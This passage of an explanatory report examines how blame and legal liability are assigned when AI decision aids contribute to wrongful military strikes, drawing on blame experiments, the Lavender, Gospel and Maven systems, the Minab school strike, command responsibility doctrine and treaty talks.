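| The user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Several differences between the experiments could explain the apparent conflict. The hacking story states which party chose the crime, while the bank audit leaves the cause open. In the versions where the AI chose the crime, it had visibly used the autonomy that people usually doubt it has. The comparisons also differ, since Carro and Lagnado compare an AI with its user, whereas the bank experiments compare a person who works with an AI with a person who works with a colleague. An AI can receive more blame than its human partner and still receive less than a human would in its place, as happened in the first bank experiment, where the AI's share was 52 and the colleague's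 59.

The response scale also affects how people assign blame. On a single scale, blaming the machine less means blaming the person more. With separate scales, people can blame both heavily, and in the version where the AI chose hacking, the two ratings add up to 123.

Another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments reverses the roles and has an AI instruct a human, which is closest to a targeting officer's situation. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause of the harm, whether the AI had asked for hacking specifically or only for money. An officer who approves a strike on a machine's recommendation also performs the last act herself. But she may believe that her target is lawful, whereas the human in the scenario knows that hacking is a crime, so observers might judge her less harshly.

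Together, the experiments suggest that officers who follow bad advice from machines would be blamed unfairly. The cadets at West Point were about as likely to change an answer for an AI as for a human analyst, and those in the three-month study were about as likely to follow a robot as a person. Yet the bank experiments imply that observers would give an officer a larger share of the blame if the bad advice she received came from a machine. Nobody has yet used the same military decision to test both how officers respond to advice and how observers blame them.

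### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

The law may add to this pressure because it cannot punish software. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. At first, 36% of them gave the AI system some of the fault. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors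 had blamed the AI, depending on how the movement is counted. A military inquiry that can discipline an officer but not her software must make a similar division, and it may be easier to find the officer than the engineer who set the cut-off.

Devitt (2022), in *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*, argues that the way armies organise decisions may create such operators. Armies tend to blame disproportionate civilian deaths on individuals, either "bad apples" who kill civilians deliberately or "mad apples" who can no longer make sound decisions under the strain of war. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whose superiors have put them where they cannot act well. Layers of software select the information these soldiers see and push them to comply with the software's assessment. After a disaster, society punishes them because it wants to hold someone responsible.

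Such soldiers may lack the knowledge they would need to be blamed fairly. Suppose software combines thermal images, a location and past movements into a theory about why a group of men are meeting in a house. An analyst who has to vouch for the theory would need to know when theories built from such data tend to be wrong. Devitt cites a medical system that learned to predict severe covid partly from whether patients had been lying down when scanned. A user who saw only the prediction could not have discovered this, however carefully they examined it.

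Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that rules of engagement, standard procedures and the law regularly produce civilian deaths that armies call accidents. Devitt expects AI targeting to apply the priorities behind those rules and procedures faster and more widely. If engineers put most of their effort into teaching a system to recognise military targets and little into teaching it to recognise schools or clinics, that imbalance will affect every operator who uses it.

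The experiments support parts of this argument by showing that people can fail to notice worthless advice and that working with an AI can increase a person's share of the blame. They do not show that observers would still blame an operator after learning how little she could have known or done. The explanation based on autonomy suggests that they might blame her less. Carro and Lagnado also found that when the story included the AI's developer, participants saw the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause. An inquiry that described the operator's working conditions and named the people who had built and approved the system might therefore divide the blame more fairly than one that began with her signature.

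If standard procedures call for soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting error to senior officers' decisions, even if the operator's behaviour looks exactly like automation bias.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One common proposal is to make operators commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. The drone operators, the West Point cadets and the cadets with robot advisers all did this. It was not enough to stop the drone operators from reversing most of the judgements the robot disagreed with. It may have helped somewhat, but these experiments can't measure the effect because none included a group that saw the advice first. The practice also helps with accountability, because if the log contains both answers, investigators can see whether the officer had formed her own view and whether the machine changed it.

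More time helps only if operators still have something to examine. The drone operators could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but the symbol had gone. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which "cognitive forcing" reduced excessive trust in AI. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by requiring a period of thought or showing the advice only when they ask for it. Its effect on decisions about lethal force remains untested.

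The evidence that training helps is promising but indirect. The West Point comparison is consistent with a benefit, but a convincing test would randomly assign officers to different courses and then give them faulty advice. Practice did not stop the weak students in Tel Aviv from overrating themselves, even after 50 trials in which they saw every result.

Labels that describe how well a system has been tested can change behaviour. Kahn and colleagues told some respondents that their adviser had undergone extensive testing and others that testing was still in progress. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases with the well-tested adviser and 4.6% with the other, while the public's rates hardly differed, at 11.7% and 11.4%. But the experimenters chose right or wrong advice at random regardless of the label, so heeding it could not make the cadets more accurate. In service, heeding the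 label would help if it was true, but would make a false label from a manufacturer more dangerous. Such a label also describes the system in general, not its confidence about a particular vehicle.

Explanations from the machine have mixed results. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt users to question an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Making the machine less humanlike has very little effect. Participants reversed 65.1% of their identifications when a plain machine disagreed by text and 67.9% when a talking humanoid disagreed.

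A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If an army halves its classifier's errors, its officers may therefore catch a smaller proportion of those that remain. The number of errors they miss could still fall, but calculations that assume a constant human detection rate would overstate the improvement.

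Devitt proposes two further tools, which still need testing with operators. One adds questions about responsibility to the interviews that researchers use to study expert decisions, so that operators can describe when they felt in control. The other treats detachment, overload and moral injury as workplace hazards that the employer must assess. Moral injury is the lasting distress of having taken part in something one believes was wrong. An army could also test officers' veto directly by planting known errors among the nominations in an exercise and measuring the proportion they reject. The interviews could then help explain why they let the others through.

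## AI-supported targeting in war and the law of command responsibility

The public evidence about AI-supported targeting in combat comes mostly from leaks, official denials and a few outside investigations. Much of it concerns Israel's war in Gaza and the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. Better evidence is scarce because armies rarely publish what they learn after the fact, and because nobody in a war knows in advance which target nominations are wrong, whereas in an exercise an army can plant errors and count how many its officers catch.

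### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used AI to find targets in Gaza much faster than analysts could. One system, the Gospel, searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that may belong to the enemy. It recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Another, Lavender, is a database that links individual men to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

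The main allegations about Lavender come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They spoke in 2024 to +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, which shared their accounts with The Guardian. According to these officers:

- Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 men;
- the military approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding that 90% of the names were correct;
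- one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval";
- early in the war, the military allowed strikes on low-ranking militants that might kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and it sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander;
- it typically attacked low-ranking men at home, with unguided bombs that destroyed the whole house.

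The Israeli military called some of these claims baseless. It said that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one, that the database only helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to verify every target independently. The directives may well require this, but officers under pressure to produce targets may not have followed them. Records of how long analysts spent on each name would help show whether they did, but the military controls those records.

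If the 90% figure was right for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men did not belong on it. The casualty limits did not adjust for such errors, because a casualty estimate assumes that the target is correct. If the military bombed 100 listed men at home under a limit of 15 per strike, ten of the men would not be militants, and the limit would allow up to 150 other people to die in those ten strikes for no military advantage.

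+972 reported that the main human check was whether the target was a man. This would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a civilian man. One officer defended the practice by saying that a junior militant did not justify more of the analysts' time, so the software's margin of error was worth accepting. That is a judgement about the value of the lives at risk, and whoever approved the 90% rate made it for every officer who used the list.

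Outsiders know less about the Gospel's accuracy. After an earlier war in May 2021, a review by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America reported that the system lacked data on what was not a target, because the military had discarded the intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected. Without those cases, engineers would find it hard to measure how often the software flags a harmless building, so a commander could not work out how likely a flagged building is to be military. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that the division using the Gospel produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, compared with about 50 per year previously.

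### Maven and the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff manage targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes how Maven cut work on target lists from hours in past conflicts to several minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

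Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, helped sift data and flag potential targets, according to several unnamed sources cited in Lyngaas's CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Public accounts do not show which targets it flagged or how thoroughly anyone checked them.

The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions. A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software. Both statements could be true of every strike in the war and still leave open which person in the chain made the crucial judgement and whether that person could have recognised a mistake.

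### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the total at 168, but there is still no final count.

The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. A preliminary American inquiry found that Central Command had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026). Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded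 them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

Anonymous officials involved in the full Pentagon inquiry described several failures to the Los Angeles Times: outdated intelligence, hurried planning, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and too much reliance on the AI in Maven. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

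This is the only inquiry finding known to connect AI with the strike. The officials criticised how people relied on the software, but only as one cause among several, and the school was already misclassified in the data before Maven received it. The inquiry's report remains unpublished, so nobody outside can check whether the officials described it fairly. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives the same causes but takes them from a Bloomberg News investigation. The details overlap so closely that this is probably the same reporting rather than independent confirmation.

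A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September 2026 to believe the strike was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. It considered this reckless, not just negligent, because the forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* adds that the experts thought the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at. Press accounts of the mission's report mention no finding about AI. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

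"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the mission did not have the Pentagon's internal records. Pentagon officials plan to withhold their own report until after the November 2026 elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' sources, although officials had described it as nearly complete for months. The Pentagon says the inquiry is continuing. As of 22 November, it had still not stated the causes of the strike, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), an article on the Russian regional news site 72news.ru that partly relays The Atlantic.

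A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. If the final law keeps that wording, the Pentagon could postpone the deadline by leaving the inquiry open, whereas a fixed date would be harder to avoid.

### Command responsibility when the subordinate is software

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to deal with crimes by subordinates. International courts have applied it since the Second World War. The main modern treaties on it are Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. They differ in detail, but a prosecutor must generally prove that a subordinate committed a crime and establish the superior's relation to the subordinate, her knowledge, and her failure to act.

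| What the prosecutor must prove | If the subordinate is a soldier | If the "subordinate" is software |
|---|---|---|
| A crime by the subordinate | He shot prisoners | A wrong output is not a crime, because software has no criminal intent |
| A superior-subordinate relation | She had the practical ability to prevent or punish his crimes | She can restrict the software or switch it off, but cannot punish it |
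| Knowledge | She knew, or should have known, of his crimes | She may know the error rate without knowing which outputs are wrong |
| Failure to prevent or punish | She did not stop him, or did not report him for prosecution | She did not suspend or correct it; punishment does not apply |

The case fails at the first row because when a classifier labels a school as a barracks, no subordinate has committed a crime that the commander could have prevented. This holds even though she might have more control over the classifier than over any soldier. Courts could extend the doctrine to machines, but they would have to replace the subordinate's crime with something like a harmful malfunction. The doctrine would then cover how commanders operate dangerous equipment instead of whether they tolerate crimes by their subordinates.

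Command responsibility still applies to the people who use the software. Suppose an officer spends 20 seconds on each strike before approving it, aware of a substantial risk that some of the targets are civilians. He may be committing a crime, at least where the law treats recklessness as sufficient for guilt. If his superior knows how he works and does nothing, she may be liable too.

Suppose a subordinate acts on a convincing but false identification from software he has good reason to trust. He has probably committed no crime, so his commander cannot be liable for failing to prevent or punish one. Software can therefore weaken the case against a commander by making her subordinates' mistakes innocent.

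The knowledge requirement depends on which text a court applies. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander should, in the circumstances, have known of the crimes. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, she must have had information that should have enabled her to conclude that they were happening or about to happen. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that such information only had to put the superior on notice that she should investigate.

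A commander who knows the error rate of a target list can be on notice that mistaken strikes are likely. If the list is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 strikes has the wrong target. But a mistaken strike is not automatically a crime. A prosecutor would also need evidence that the commander knew, or should have known, about unlawful conduct, such as officers approving strikes without checking the targets.

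The failure element also has limits, because the law requires only measures that are necessary, reasonable and within the superior's power. In 2018, appeal judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little he could do about troops in another country. A commander using a classifier could reasonably test it on local data, give officers more time, or stop strikes after a confirmed mistake. Even if she had the software reprogrammed, she would still have to report an officer who had knowingly misused it.

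### A commander's direct liability for an attack

A commander who orders an attack can be guilty of a crime herself, whatever her subordinates did. In that case, the targeting software is a tool she used, like a map or a missile. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If they are unsure whether a normally civilian building, such as a school, is being used for military action, they must presume that it isn't.

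An officer who breaks these rules has not necessarily committed a crime. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor would have to prove, for example, that she intentionally directed an attack against civilians, or launched an attack knowing that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient in cases of attacks on civilians. The choice of standard could decide the case of an officer who strikes a vehicle that is 69% likely to be a rocket launcher. She knows there is a 31% risk that it is some other vehicle, which might make her reckless, but she does not know that she is attacking civilians.

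Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators of Minab would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. The commander, or her advisers, must know where the intelligence came from. This test is sensible, and it applies equally to human informants and machines. A commander might reasonably rely on Maven to organise a list of targets, but it would be unreasonable to rely on it to detect outdated entries if nobody had established that it could.

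A state is also responsible for violations by its armed forces even when no individual is guilty, and it may owe compensation to the victims. If the Minab attack resulted from many small failures, no single officer may have known enough to be convicted, but the United States could still be responsible. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Rome Statute, so the International Criminal Court is unlikely to decide either question.

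### Those who set parameters and connect systems

People who never see the target make part of the judgement in an AI-supported strike. Someone decided that 90% accuracy in a sample was good enough for Lavender, and someone set how many expected civilian deaths an officer could accept. If the reported limit of 15 or 20 for a junior militant led to clearly excessive harm, whoever issued it could be liable for ordering the attacks, a more direct charge than command responsibility. A defence lawyer would reply that it was only an upper limit and that officers still had to judge each strike, but this argument would be weak if superiors knew that officers had only 20 seconds to do so.

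The people who connect databases influence targeting less visibly. In the Minab case, the analyst's 2019 observation might have prevented the strike if it had reached the planners. Whoever was responsible for the separate systems may not have known about the school and almost certainly did not intend to harm it. Criminal law is poorly suited to such failures because a person who helps someone commit a crime is usually liable only if they at least knew about it. An administrative inquiry could still examine who knew that the systems were separate and who had the money and authority to connect them.

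Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data in Maven, but that users often develop an understanding of such tools that differs from the contract. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described almost this situation as a way for the tracing condition to fail. If Palantir or senior officers knew that staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence, they should have corrected that expectation.

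After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. According to one person familiar with the work, it has already found some. This suggests an automatic check was technically possible, but does not prove that leaving it out was negligent. American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier fault, because doing so would discourage repairs.

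Victims would also find it hard to sue a supplier in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from liability for design defects on three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the contractor must have warned the government of any dangers it knew about that the government did not. A written warning therefore helps protect the company and makes the official who received it more answerable. It is uncertain whether this defence would cover software that changes every few weeks.

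Suppliers may also try to limit how armies use their products. Anthropic insisted on some restrictions and ended up in a legal battle with the Pentagon. Such restrictions could prevent uses for which a model is unreliable, but they would also give a private company some control over military decisions without putting it in the chain of command.

### Whether a logged probability proves knowledge

Suppose a log shows that a classifier gave a vehicle a 0.69 probability of being a launcher, and that the commander had the entry open for 12 seconds before she ordered the strike. A prosecutor can use the log to show what probability was on her screen and for how long. Without it, she could say that her staff had assured her the vehicle was a launcher.

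If the screen showed 0.95, the same log would help her, because she could say that 0.95 was the only figure she had, even if only 69% of the vehicles with that score were launchers. To rebut this, the prosecutor would have to prove that she had seen, or should have asked for, test results showing that the software was overconfident. A probability is therefore useful evidence only if there are also records of how well such probabilities had matched the facts and who had received those results.

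A log also does not prove that anyone read it. The Yugoslav tribunal held that information available to a superior could count against her even if she had not looked at it. That rule is reasonable for a report on her desk but would be harsh for one entry among tens of thousands. The observation about Minab was in a system that the planners may not even have been able to search. Such a record is strong evidence that the armed forces as an institution had the information, but weak evidence that a particular commander did.

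A superior may learn more from totals than from single entries. If a headquarters approves 1,000 strikes with an average probability of 0.90 that the target is correct, and the probabilities are accurate, about 100 strikes will have the wrong target. A superior who receives that total in each monthly summary cannot claim she thought mistakes were rare. If the summaries also show that her officers spend 20 seconds on each case, she has notice that they may not be verifying targets, which is the kind of knowledge that command responsibility requires.

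An investigator would learn most from a log that recorded the date of the underlying intelligence, the software version, what each person saw and for how long, and any objections. For Minab, the age of the last image that anyone had checked might have been more useful than a probability, because a system can assign a high probability to a match between a building and its database entry even when the entry is years out of date.

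According to an opinion article about AI and oversight in War on the Rocks, investigators of a mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. If nobody can trace how software nominated a target, investigators cannot do this, and the army cannot learn from the mistake. Detailed logs would only partly solve the problem, since they may record an output without explaining it. They also create accountability only if someone outside the chain of command can obtain them.

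Detailed logs might make some commanders more cautious about asking for information, because an officer who never requests a system's error rate leaves less evidence that she knew it. An army could prevent this by requiring commanders to obtain the figures before using a system, so that not knowing them would itself be a breach of duty.

### Fast approval and better tools

Critics argue that human approval is not control when people lack the time or means to check what they are approving. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The hearing was part of an inquiry into the human rights effects of military AI, announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence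 in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission, a body of the House of Representatives, can take evidence but cannot pass laws.

The number of strikes alone does not show that people approved them carelessly. Critics can point to a much-repeated calculation, cited in War on the Rocks, that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure is correct only if one team makes all the decisions, one after another. Ten teams working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes for each, and planners had prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. An inquiry would need to know how many people reviewed each target, how long they spent, and whether they had any evidence besides Maven's output.

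Even 14 minutes would be of little use to a reviewer who had only the outdated database entry, while one with a recent satellite image of Minab might have noticed the football pitch within seconds.

Supporters of AI targeting reply that refusing a more accurate system can also be culpable. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods of attack to minimise civilian harm. In the launcher case, the analyst working alone would identify 160 of 200 launchers but mistake 160 of 800 other vehicles for launchers, so half of her strikes would be wrong. The improved classifier would identify 180 launchers and mistake only eight other vehicles for launchers. A commander who had both available but insisted on using the analyst alone would be choosing 152 more wrong strikes per 1,000 vehicles. The commander would need a good reason, such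 as evidence that the enemy had learned to deceive the classifier.

The argument is persuasive when the improvement is proven in similar conditions and the number of strikes stays the same. But armies usually adopt these systems partly to strike more often. If an army cuts its error rate from 20% to 10% but increases its strikes from 100 to 400, its wrong strikes rise from 20 to 40. The Israeli military has emphasised that AI can make attacks more precise. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 doubted this because Israeli forces had flattened whole urban areas with heavy explosives. Choosing a building more precisely does not protect the neighbours if the bomb is large enough to destroy their homes too.

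An army could also use a better system to check its decisions rather than to attack faster. An article in War on the Rocks proposes AI that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It might flag that an image was several years old or that a strike would wreck peace talks. The article also acknowledges that people may defer to such a system, and that questioning it could use up the time it saves. The proposal would work best if the checking system had different data from the system making the recommendations, because two programs that both read the outdated entry for Minab would probably produce the same result.

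### American policy

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires designers to make sure people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force with these weapons. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. The directive was still in force in May 2026, according to Lyngaas.

It is also a policy about weapon systems, so software that gives people targets to attack by other means appears to fall largely outside it. Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but also places no explicit limits on where armies may use AI in the process leading to a strike. A rule on decision support could set minimum conditions for approval, such as a recent image and evidence from a second source.

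In April 2026, Hegseth told Congress that the military would soon have a command dedicated to autonomous warfare. He has also dismissed some limits meant to protect civilians as "stupid rules of engagement". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch responded that focusing only on maximum lethality is incompatible with protecting civilians (Common Dreams, *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*).

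According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon has cut its staff working on civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. These staff might have provided a second check, but none of them reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have caught the mistake. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the department's work on civilian harm in May 2026, but a review of how an organisation works cannot establish who is guilty of a particular strike.

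Congress has the power to demand more information. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists what members should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Members may have difficulty getting answers. According to The Atlantic, as relayed by 72news.ru, Hegseth stopped supporting congressional visits to Central Command's region unless he personally approved them, and the Pentagon turned down requests from senators of both parties.

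### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. At its review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend its legal form, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. They did not adopt a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The instrument could become a binding protocol or remain a set of voluntary principles.

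Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

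The conference decides by consensus, so any member can block a treaty. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, nobody is responsible for the lack of a treaty if two or more states are ready to block one, because no single state could have secured it. A General Assembly process would avoid the veto, although states that opposed the resulting treaty could refuse to join. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a call to negotiate an instrument.

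Even a binding treaty might not cover cases like Gaza or Minab, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. By official accounts, people approved the targets in both wars, so neither Lavender nor Maven would clearly qualify. To cover them, the experts would have to write rules on what information and how much time a person needs before approving a target. Several of the states with the most advanced systems would probably resist such rules.
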